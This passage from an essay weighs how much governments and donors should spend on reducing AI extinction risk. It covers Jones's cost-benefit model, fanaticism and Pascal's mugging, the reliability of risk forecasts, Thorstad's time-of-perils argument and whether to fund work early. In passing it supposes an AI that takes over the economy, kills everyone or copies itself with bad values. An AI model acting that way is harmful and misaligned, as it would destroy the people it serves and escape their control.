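| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
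| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

Very effective mitigation lowers the best budget, because a smaller sum removes most of the avoidable risk. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget nearly doubles, to 29.5%.

### Why the best spending is sometimes zero

Since most of these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations and drew the inputs at random each time. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0% to 99%, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years.

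In the model's simulations, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, so a budget between zero and 1% was best in fewer than 2%.

Jones derives an approximate condition for doing nothing:

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness now means the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. Years is the time until the danger arrives. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. If the danger arrives in ten years, a 40-year-old with forty years to live will have thirty left, so Jones reduces the value of that person's life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Half of a 1% risk is removable, so willingness to pay is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6.

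The baseline passes easily:

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

If a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk, it fails:

0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6

The two calculations assume the same danger and value of life and differ only in tractability. The best budget drops abruptly as tractability falls, from 7.2% of GDP when spending a year's GDP would eliminate a fifth of the removable risk to zero when it would eliminate a tenth. The best budget also falls to zero if the removable share is five times smaller or the initial risk is ten times smaller.

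A sceptic who believes that nobody knows how to make AI safer can therefore accept the $10 million price and the 1% risk and still conclude that the right budget is zero. Answering that sceptic requires evidence that the work reduces the danger. More evidence about the size of the danger would help only if it showed the danger to be much larger.

The 33.1% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't evidence that AI risk work has a one in three chance of being useless. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, only 12.8% of the simulations gave a budget of zero, and the average budget rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. A government that doesn't know which simulation is closest to the truth should look for the single budget that does best across all of them, which may be higher or lower than the 8.1% average. That budget can be above zero even when there is a substantial chance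 that the spending will achieve nothing.

### Checking the size of the answer

The model seems to count time incorrectly. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so by the ordinary cost-benefit test the spending costs more than three times what it is worth. Yet the model's best plan is to spend even more, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

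The model counts ten years of spending when it works out how far the risk falls. But it values life in years of consumption and then appears to charge people for only one year of reduced consumption. If they have to cut their consumption for all ten years, the cost is ten times as high, and the years drop out of the condition:

effectiveness × willingness to pay = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The baseline now fails. Without the approximation, the result is about 0.4, so the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety. Most of the simulations would probably give zero spending too, because the baseline values are near the middle of the simulated ranges. Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari raises this problem, and Jones repeats the main claims in the abstract of the published chapter.

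The correction weakens the claim that a 1% risk justifies spending several percent of GDP, but larger risks can still justify it. If the risk is 5%, the median AI researcher's estimate, and the other baseline values are unchanged, the optimal budget in the corrected model is around 8% of GDP a year.

The rough calculation still supports more spending when its inputs are smaller. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by $10 million gives $1,000 per person for the whole period. For 340 million Americans over ten years, that is $34 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. This is a third of the $100 billion a year that Jones's slides call "straightforward to justify", but still far more than anyone spends on AI risk work today.

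The rough calculation gives a positive budget and the corrected baseline gives zero because they make different assumptions about how much risk the first dollars remove. The rough calculation assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 at every level of spending, which means that the first dollars remove much more risk than later ones, as with logarithmic returns. In the full model, the first dollar removes only slightly more risk than the billionth, since a billion dollars is a tiny fraction of the sums the model's curve covers. Such a curve might suit a stockpile of masks, where each mask protects about as well as the last, but it suits research less well, since returns to research are probably closer to logarithmic.

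Suppose the field spends $1.5 billion a year, and Americans pay $15 billion to double that for ten years. If they count only American lives, a 1% risk of everyone dying means 3.4 million expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the extra money is worth spending if it prevents 1,500 of those deaths, or about one in 2,300.

On Jones's baseline curve, spending $15 billion would remove only about one part in 6,000 of the danger, so it fails the cost-benefit test. If doubling spending removes 10% of the danger, the benefit is more than 200 times the cost, and if it removes only 1%, the benefit is still about 23 times the cost. With logarithmic returns, the best budget is above zero unless the work achieves nothing or does harm. So a sceptic who accepts a 1% risk and the government's price for a life needs a strong claim about tractability to reject a modest programme. A programme that costs several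 percent of GDP is much easier to reject.

### Other economists' calculations

Like Jones, Shulman and Thornley conclude in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify large spending, in their case on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They object to basing government policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because many voters don't believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if those people never existed. A government that did believe this would also have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, which no democracy would accept.

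Their alternative is to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis consistently. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe per century, or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which is five in nine of the world's population. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is then

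5/9 × 1.85% = 1.03%

The risk of dying in a catastrophe is about 1% after allowing for people who will die of something else first, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. By the same arithmetic, the risk from AI alone is between 0.5% and 0.6%, although Ord's figure for AI includes disasters that might leave most people alive.

Shulman and Thornley then ask which measures are worth their cost. For pandemics, they name better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, safer laboratories, and methods for detecting engineered pathogens. A government can estimate what these measures cost and roughly what they do. They conclude that governments should spend much more, and that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave great weight to future generations. Refuges meant to help civilisation recover after a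 catastrophe are an exception. They do little for people alive today, so a government should build them only if its citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who acts for humanity as a whole. An AI system that takes over the economy might raise growth from 1.75% a year to as much as 30% or 40%, or it might kill everyone. They calculate how much risk the planner would accept for that growth, and ask how much the planner would pay to remove it.

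The answers depend heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, so even vast wealth adds little for people who already live well. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individuals support, but warn that nobody has established how such values apply to human extinction.

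The share of consumption worth giving up for safety varies just as much. With a 1% risk of immediate extinction, ordinary growth and the same discount rate, their formulas imply that the planner would give up about 11% of consumption for ever if θ is 1, and about 93% if θ is 1.5. When θ is 1.5, the formulas value humanity's future at about 14,000 years of present consumption, compared with 180 years for the remaining life of an American in Jones's analysis. No safety agency values lives anywhere near that highly. When θ is 1, the value is about 380 years, which is much closer to the government figure, and part of it belongs to people who are not yet born. The 11% result is therefore more credible than the 93% one.

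| | Jones | Shulman and Thornley | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Extinction caused by AI, at a single moment | At least 5 billion deaths from nuclear war, a pandemic or AI | Extinction after an AI takeover, at once or later |
| Whose welfare counts | People alive today | People alive today | Humanity over time, with later welfare discounted |
| What the money buys | A reduction in risk that follows an assumed curve | Particular measures | Removal of the risk |

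The last row of the table matters most to a funder. The 11% of consumption that a planner would pay to remove a risk is the maximum price for a solution that works. Similarly, people with a fatal disease might give up most of what they own for a cure, but they would be foolish to pay a clinic that doesn't have one.

### From a justified total to a justified grant

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input in these calculations. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold. One commenter asked how much each dollar was supposed to reduce the risk, and added that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's curve leaves out this possibility because it assumes that more money always reduces the risk.

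Lashkari objects that Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development, when most proposals for reducing the danger would also change how companies develop AI. He also suggests that, since nobody knows the true probabilities, a government might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible ones. This approach would favour more spending if the main uncertainty was how large the danger is, but less if it was whether safety work helps. He still praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data.

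There is also a limit to how much the field could spend well. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher, including computing, that would pay for 310,000 researchers, roughly a hundred times as many as the field has now. A budget of that size would take years to build, and much of the early money would probably go to existing work relabelled as AI risk research.

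Slowing AI development could use up 1% of GDP in lost income without hiring anyone. Jones lists it as one possible strategy, along with concentrating on narrow systems for purposes such as medical research. But delay also means losing whatever AI would have achieved in that time. In his slides, Jones repeats his earlier finding that even quite cautious people would accept a 25% risk of extinction from AI if it also halved the death rate from everything else. For anyone who believes AI could do that, the loss from a slowdown is much larger than the lost income alone.

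Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly, but doubts that governments will act on it. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also destroy a city or end civilisation. In 2022 an American spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She estimates that the programme behind that mission cost at most $3 billion and halved a risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that would save about 4,100 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones values a life at the end of ten years at $7.5 million, so by his standard the United States should have spent more.

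That conclusion depends on Chevalier's stated assumption that more money would have bought equally cheap protection. If the first telescopes and the first mission were the best opportunities, saving the next life would cost more than $0.75 million, and spending no more might be reasonable. Her figures are also rough guesses, but they suggest that governments can get good value from preventing very unlikely disasters, at least when engineers know what to build.

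Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so a lack of public support probably doesn't explain the low spending. Chevalier suggests that people find it hard to judge how much to spend on very improbable events, and that this will be harder still for AI, where even the probability is subjective. She also expects governments to leave the spending to one another, because every country benefits when one of them prevents extinction. If the United States restricts its AI companies, other countries may take more risks to get ahead. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which can reason that the race will continue without it. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research.

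Free-riding matters less for a small programme than for a large one. The $15 billion programme, with a doubling that removed 1% of the danger, passed its cost-benefit test even with Americans paying the full cost and only American lives counted. A government that gives up several percent of GDP to protect the whole world has a strong reason to ask other countries to share the cost.

Even a correct total doesn't justify any particular grant. A river town may be right to spend $30 million on flood defence and still build its wall in a place that never floods. Jones's calculation could support a large budget for AI risk work without showing whether interpretability research, a treaty or a training programme should get any of it. A grant-maker still has to estimate how much each project would reduce the danger, and money spent on a project with no plausible way to reduce it is wasted.

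Jones's model compares mitigation only with consumption, so a project that passes its test is a better use of money than what people would otherwise have bought for themselves. A donor choosing between charities needs a higher standard. Suppose that a health charity can save a life for $5,000, a two-thousandth of what the government would pay. The $15 billion needed to double AI risk work for ten years would then save 3 million lives if given to the charity. If the donor counts everyone alive today equally, a 1% risk of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, so the doubling would have to remove 3.75% of the danger to do as much good. It would do more good than the charity if it removed 10% of the danger, but less if it removed 1%. A government might therefore fund AI risk work while a donor who accepts the same estimate of the danger gives to the health charity.

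## Small probabilities, unreliable estimates and the long-term future

Someone may think there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and still expect their own career to change that figure by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A sceptic who calls AI risk work a bet on tiny odds is usually right about the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe, but the catastrophe itself may still be fairly likely.

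### One worker's share

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the 1,100 full-time workers in the 2025 headcount together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Nobody has measured their effect, which could be zero or negative. The average worker's share is

1% ÷ 1,100 = about 9 in a million

With 8 billion people alive, that comes to some 73,000 expected lives per worker.

The next recruit may add less. If the risk is 5%, returns are logarithmic and doubling the field would remove a tenth of the risk, then one more worker lowers the risk by about 6.6 in a million, which saves an expected 52,000 lives. If doubling the field would remove only a hundredth of the risk, one more worker saves an expected 5,200 lives.

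Nobody could point to the people saved, or to the workers who saved them.

Voters are in a similar position, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out. Suppose a vote has a one in a million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 50 million citizens. The vote is then worth an expected $5,000 to the country. It will almost certainly change nothing, but few people think that makes voting irrational. The comparison is limited, because past elections give some idea of how often one vote decides the result, while the one percentage point in the illustration is only an assumption.

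### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

If small chances of large benefits can justify action, how small can those chances be? In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who tells the philosopher Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day. The expected gain is about 100 days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

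The trick works because Pascal names his probability before he hears the promise, so the mugger can then promise enough to outweigh it. The share of 9 in a million is about 90 billion times larger than Pascal's probability. It also rests on some evidence that AI systems can behave dangerously and that researchers can reduce this, whereas the mugger offers only his word.

A view is fanatical if it prefers a sufficiently enormous benefit to a modest but certain one, however small the chance of getting the enormous benefit. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The donor can instead fund research that has a minute chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future, on computers made from an exotic form of matter. The research has the higher expected value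 even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this conclusion deeply counterintuitive, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences.

One of his arguments starts with saving a single life for certain. Most people would gladly exchange that for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives. They might then let the chance fall by another millionth of its value in order to save vastly more people, and so on. After about 14 million such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a million. If each exchange was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the certain life. Anyone who disagrees must hold that, at some step, no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny drop in the odds.

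Wilkinson grants that some people will accept this. He thinks it is worse that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect. For example, suppose they avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much value can count. The importance of saving more lives then depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, so before choosing a charity, a donor might need to know how many ancient Egyptians lived happily.

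The philosopher Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, a rule similar to one Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. One of his reasons is that people who always maximise expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Another is that people only live once. Someone who could repeat a gamble indefinitely would eventually average close to its expected value, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble that often.

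Wilkinson replies that this matters less for moral choices, because so many people make them that the gains and losses average out across the world. His reply works better for malaria than for AI. Bednet donors make many separate gambles, some of which succeed, but the 1,100 workers are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe, so if it happens, all of them will have failed.

Ignoring small probabilities also raises a problem about how to divide up the possibilities. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some gambles have only improbable outcomes, and that intuitively people shouldn't ignore any of them. For instance, each ticket in a billion-ticket raffle is very unlikely to win, yet one of them will. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, finds troubling results both for "reckless" views, which pursue tiny chances of enormous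 value, and for "timid" views, which refuse to.

### Whether AI risk work depends on fanaticism

A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities can exclude Pascal's mugger without excluding AI risk work. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American's risk of dying in a car accident is about 0.1% per decade, or roughly 0.3 in a million per day. Someone who ignored every probability below 1 in 100,000 would therefore see no reason to fasten a seatbelt today.

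*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible, but denies that this justifies sacrifices for any one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. A seatbelt reduces a person's risk over a lifetime of journeys, which is much larger than the risk of any one journey. But if those journeys can be counted together, there is some reason to count a field of workers together too, and in the illustration they lower the risk by one percentage point. The analogy is imperfect because one person makes all the journeys, while each worker decides separately. A funder can avoid this problem by paying for many workers at once. A hundred average workers would lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, or 1 in 1,100, which few people would treat as zero.

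Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for rounding down. It argues that evidence usually isn't precise enough to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that people sometimes have good reason to treat such outcomes as impossible. The evidence on many research projects is this imprecise. Nobody can tell, for example, whether a particular interpretability grant has a 9 in a million chance of averting disaster or 9 in a billion. But the illustration's 9 in a million comes from dividing an estimate for the whole field, so a funder who doubts it should ask whether the field's effect is anywhere near one percentage point.

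### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. They argue that a forecaster cannot convince a sceptic with past cases, as an insurer can with accidents involving similar drivers, because nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Forecasters also have no model of technology and politics comparable to the one astronomers use to work out how often huge asteroids strike, which is based on thousands of small impacts and some physics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

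A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Confidently telling which is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another rule. So a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% when it is really one in a million could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They find the reasons for suspecting underestimates less persuasive and don't discuss them, since they are arguing against using high estimates to justify restrictions.

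Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament in late 2022 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and payments for persuading others. Bengio cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median of 5% falls within the middle half of the experts' estimates. Both exercises are old by the standards of AI, so they are poor evidence of what experts think now.

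Estimates of the risk also depend on how people combine their uncertainties. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and warns that averages can mislead when each step in a chain of probabilities is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For example, someone who is 90% confident that the risk is one in a million, but gives a 10% chance to its being one in ten, probably lives in a very safe world. Yet if they decide by expected value, they should use a risk of about 1%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the optimistic view is wrong. Being unsure of an estimate is therefore not in itself a reason to use a lower one. But the 10% is also a guess, and the expected risk is almost proportional to it.

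*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), a reply from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities even to such events and says they can be useful for policy. A decision to ignore the risk also relies on a probability, whether or not anyone states it. If the programme that doubles spending on AI risk work for $15 billion over ten years would remove 1% of the danger, it passes the government's usual cost-benefit test whenever the risk of extinction is above about 0.04%, which is about a ninth of the superforecasters' median estimate. A government that rejects the programme because the risk is unknowable is acting as if the risk were below that threshold or the work less effective.

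Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They mainly oppose restrictions on AI development. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess cannot provide one. This is a strong argument against banning open models on the basis of a survey, but a much weaker one against a research grant, which restricts nobody. They also accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. One reader of their essay added that the same uncertainty applies to their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

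Another reader pointed out that even a perfect forecast of the probability of catastrophe, such as 3%, would not show funders how much a policy or grant could reduce it. We can calculate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts. But AI companies both create the danger and try to make their systems controllable, partly because customers want that, so it is unclear what would happen without safety work.

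### The argument from the long-term future

If future people count too, the stakes become much larger. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of an action is its effect on the long-term future. They start by estimating how many people might live. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With 10 billion people in each century and only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long, the expected number of future people is at least

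0.001 × 10 million × 10 billion = 100 trillion

They add the moral claim that suffering and happiness matter equally whenever they occur. They think it is clearly better to save two people from torture in a hundred years than one person in ten years.

It follows that a small reduction in the risk of extinction can do enormous good. In their AI example, £1 billion of grants lowers the chance of a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless by 0.001 percentage points. A £10,000 donation pays for a hundred-thousandth of that, lowering the chance by one in 10 billion. Multiplied by 100 trillion people, this reduction is worth 10,000 lives, while the best health charities save about four lives for the same money.

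The question of fanaticism is more pressing here, because a one in 10 billion chance is far smaller than 9 in a million. Even the whole £1 billion buys only a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the calculation for the future population also depends on a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years. A donor who ignores very small probabilities could accept that future people matter and still reject the argument.

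In *Summary*, Thornley distinguishes two longtermist claims, one about which actions have the best effects and one about what people should do. A donor could accept the first without feeling obliged to act on it. Greaves and colleagues argue that people are obliged to act when the benefits are much greater and the personal sacrifice is small, as when a passer-by could save a child drowning in a shallow pond.

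### Effects nobody can foresee

A common objection is that nobody can predict the effects of their actions centuries ahead, so people should concentrate on the near future. Greaves and colleagues agree that this is true of many actions, but not all. They compare the world to a golf ball blown around a windy green, which moves unpredictably but will stay in a hole if it falls into one. Extinction is permanent in the same way, so someone who makes it less likely can expect to affect the distant future without predicting anything else about it. Greaves and colleagues think AI could create other lasting outcomes, since a system with great influence could copy itself and last indefinitely, with good or bad values.

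In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows how easily this reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. A stranger in a pub persuades Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives. The stranger then points out that any action might affect the risk of extinction. For example, driving to one shop instead of another could cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that he could invent an equally silly story about the other shop, so the risks cancel out. The stranger answers that the risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so much at stake, even the smallest difference should decide where to shop.

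A shopper has no evidence about whether a trip to the shop will make the distant future better or worse, so it is reasonable to ignore that effect. AI risk work falls between this case and deflecting an asteroid, where the benefit is clear. Researchers have evidence that some methods reduce dangerous behaviour, but safety work might also speed up AI or give false reassurance. If a project is as likely to cause a lasting catastrophe as to prevent one, the length of the future is no reason to fund it. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) notes that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks and choices. The case for a particular project therefore depends on evidence about that project's effects.

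### Thorstad's result

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that a more dangerous present often does not make it more important to reduce the danger, though many people assume it does. The paper uses a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

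If humanity survives this century, it gains the value of this century and then has a chance of 1 − r of gaining the next, (1 − r)² of gaining the one after that, and so on. Survival is therefore worth

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by f × r. The action is worth

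(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

If the risk of extinction, r, is the same every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. For example, if r is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. If r is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth fifty centuries. In both cases the action is worth a tenth of a century. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity, but also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterwards.

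If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. The action is worth more if later centuries grow more valuable, but not much more if the risk is high. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the argument, calculates that if a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10% cut in risk is still worth less than five times the value of the present century when r is 20%.

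With 10 billion people in each century, a tenth of a century is still worth a billion lives. The result mainly undermines claims that AI risk work is thousands of times better than everything else. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives, and the £10,000 donation saves about five expected lives instead of 10,000, hardly more than the four saved by giving to a health charity.

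Defenders can reply that the risk will not stay at 20%. On the "time of perils" view, humanity has gained dangerous technology before learning to manage it, and will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, measured in multiples of the present century's value, if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

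| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing existential risk now is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should try hard to survive, while the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

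Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, so soon. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser rarely explain how this would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century, and a hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, when most of the real danger comes from technology, and that governments may not spend the amount that is optimal in the model.

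He leaves out the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting one body in control that can manage the other risks. This may be the most relevant possibility for AI risk work, though such an outcome might be unwelcome for other reasons. The danger from AI may also come only once, but other risks could still keep the expected future short. If engineered pandemics alone kept a 3% risk of extinction per century, the expected future after this century's danger would be only about 33 centuries.

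The reply holds even if we are unsure that the risk will fall. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the £10,000 donation is worth about 8,000 lives. Someone who gives this only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should still value the donation at about 85 lives. Thorstad's objections would bring the figure down to that of a health charity only if they showed that a safe future is very improbable. However, nearly all of the 85 lives come from that 1% chance, so a donor who is wary of basing decisions on improbable outcomes has reason to be wary here too.

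### If only people alive today count

The 73,000 lives in the first illustration are all those of people alive today, so the figure doesn't depend on any view about future generations. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worthwhile for living people alone, and standard cost-benefit analysis supports a modest programme on that basis if the work is even slightly effective. For living people, the same proportional cut is also more valuable when the risk is higher. Halving a 20% risk saves ten times as many of them as halving a 2% risk.

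But much of the longtermist arithmetic depends on counting future generations. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence system would halve a one-in-a-million extinction risk this century, and they put the cost at $400 per life saved, counting future generations. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the system saves an expected 4,000 lives at $5 million each. An American safety agency would accept that cost, but a health charity could save a thousand times as many people with the same money.

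Some people care about making lives go well but see no value in creating more of them. Greaves and colleagues reply that such people can still be longtermists, because AI could affect how well future people live as well as whether they exist. These people would still have a reason to work on the values of lasting AI systems, but they would not count the loss of the 100 trillion future lives when judging how bad extinction would be.

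For a donor who counts only people alive today, the £10,000 given to AI risk work is worth at most 0.8 lives, a fifth of what the health charity achieves. To match the charity, the £1 billion of grants would have to lower the risk by 0.005 percentage points instead of the assumed 0.001, and no existing method can measure that difference.

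## Whether to prepare early or wait

Someone who believes that AI risk work is worth funding can still think that most of it should happen later. AI may develop in a way that makes early work useless, in which case it would have been better to save the money.

### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that early work becomes obsolete. A safety method usually suits a particular kind of system, and nobody knows which kind will turn out to be dangerous. Toby Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, did not exist nine years earlier. Some work survives such changes. Learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues first tried on simulated robots, later worked on chatbots. But a funder in 2017 could not have known which methods would carry over.

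Later researchers will also know more. They will have better tools and will be able to experiment on the dangerous systems themselves, or on similar ones. AI may also do much of the research cheaply, as the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues already did for failures that benchmarks can measure. If an agent could soon do a piece of research in a weekend, a foundation that pays someone to spend a year on it now wastes most of its money.

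These arguments support saving the money and spending it on AI risk later, but they don't show that it should go to another cause instead.

### Ord's considerations

Ord set out the considerations on both sides in a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. The one that favours waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to reduce it. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have achieved more by starting later.

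Other considerations favour working early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a field is going in the wrong direction and, if so, redirecting it. For example, funders may be training specialists in one danger when they need people who can work on several. Discovering this in the first year rather than the tenth would allow them to improve nine more years of training.

Self-improvement is also more useful the earlier it happens. A student who gets a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. Similarly, the earlier an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

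Early work can also make the field grow. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can multiply labour much more, and Ord thinks one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But recruitment slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

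Finally, some work has to happen in sequence. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety research needs a long series of discoveries, each building on the last, a large team that starts late may not finish in time. Ord is least sure of this argument. Examples from business suggest that it justifies starting only a couple of years ahead.

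He thinks that, because of nearsightedness, specific research done early might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much early as later. In 2014 he therefore recommended putting more emphasis on building up the field for a decade, and doing more direct research in the decades after that. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a danger is credible, to win academic respect, or to keep supporters interested, since a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to sustain.

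### A year of work now or later

A simple calculation shows how growth of the field can outweigh nearsightedness. Assume that a year of research now has a 30% chance of being relevant to the systems that turn out to matter, and a year of research later has a 90% chance. By then the field is five times as large. If returns are logarithmic, the next worker in a field five times as large achieves a fifth as much, so the relative values are

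now: 0.30 ÷ 1 = 0.30
later: 0.90 ÷ 5 = 0.18

Research now is worth two thirds more, even though it will probably prove irrelevant. The table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions.

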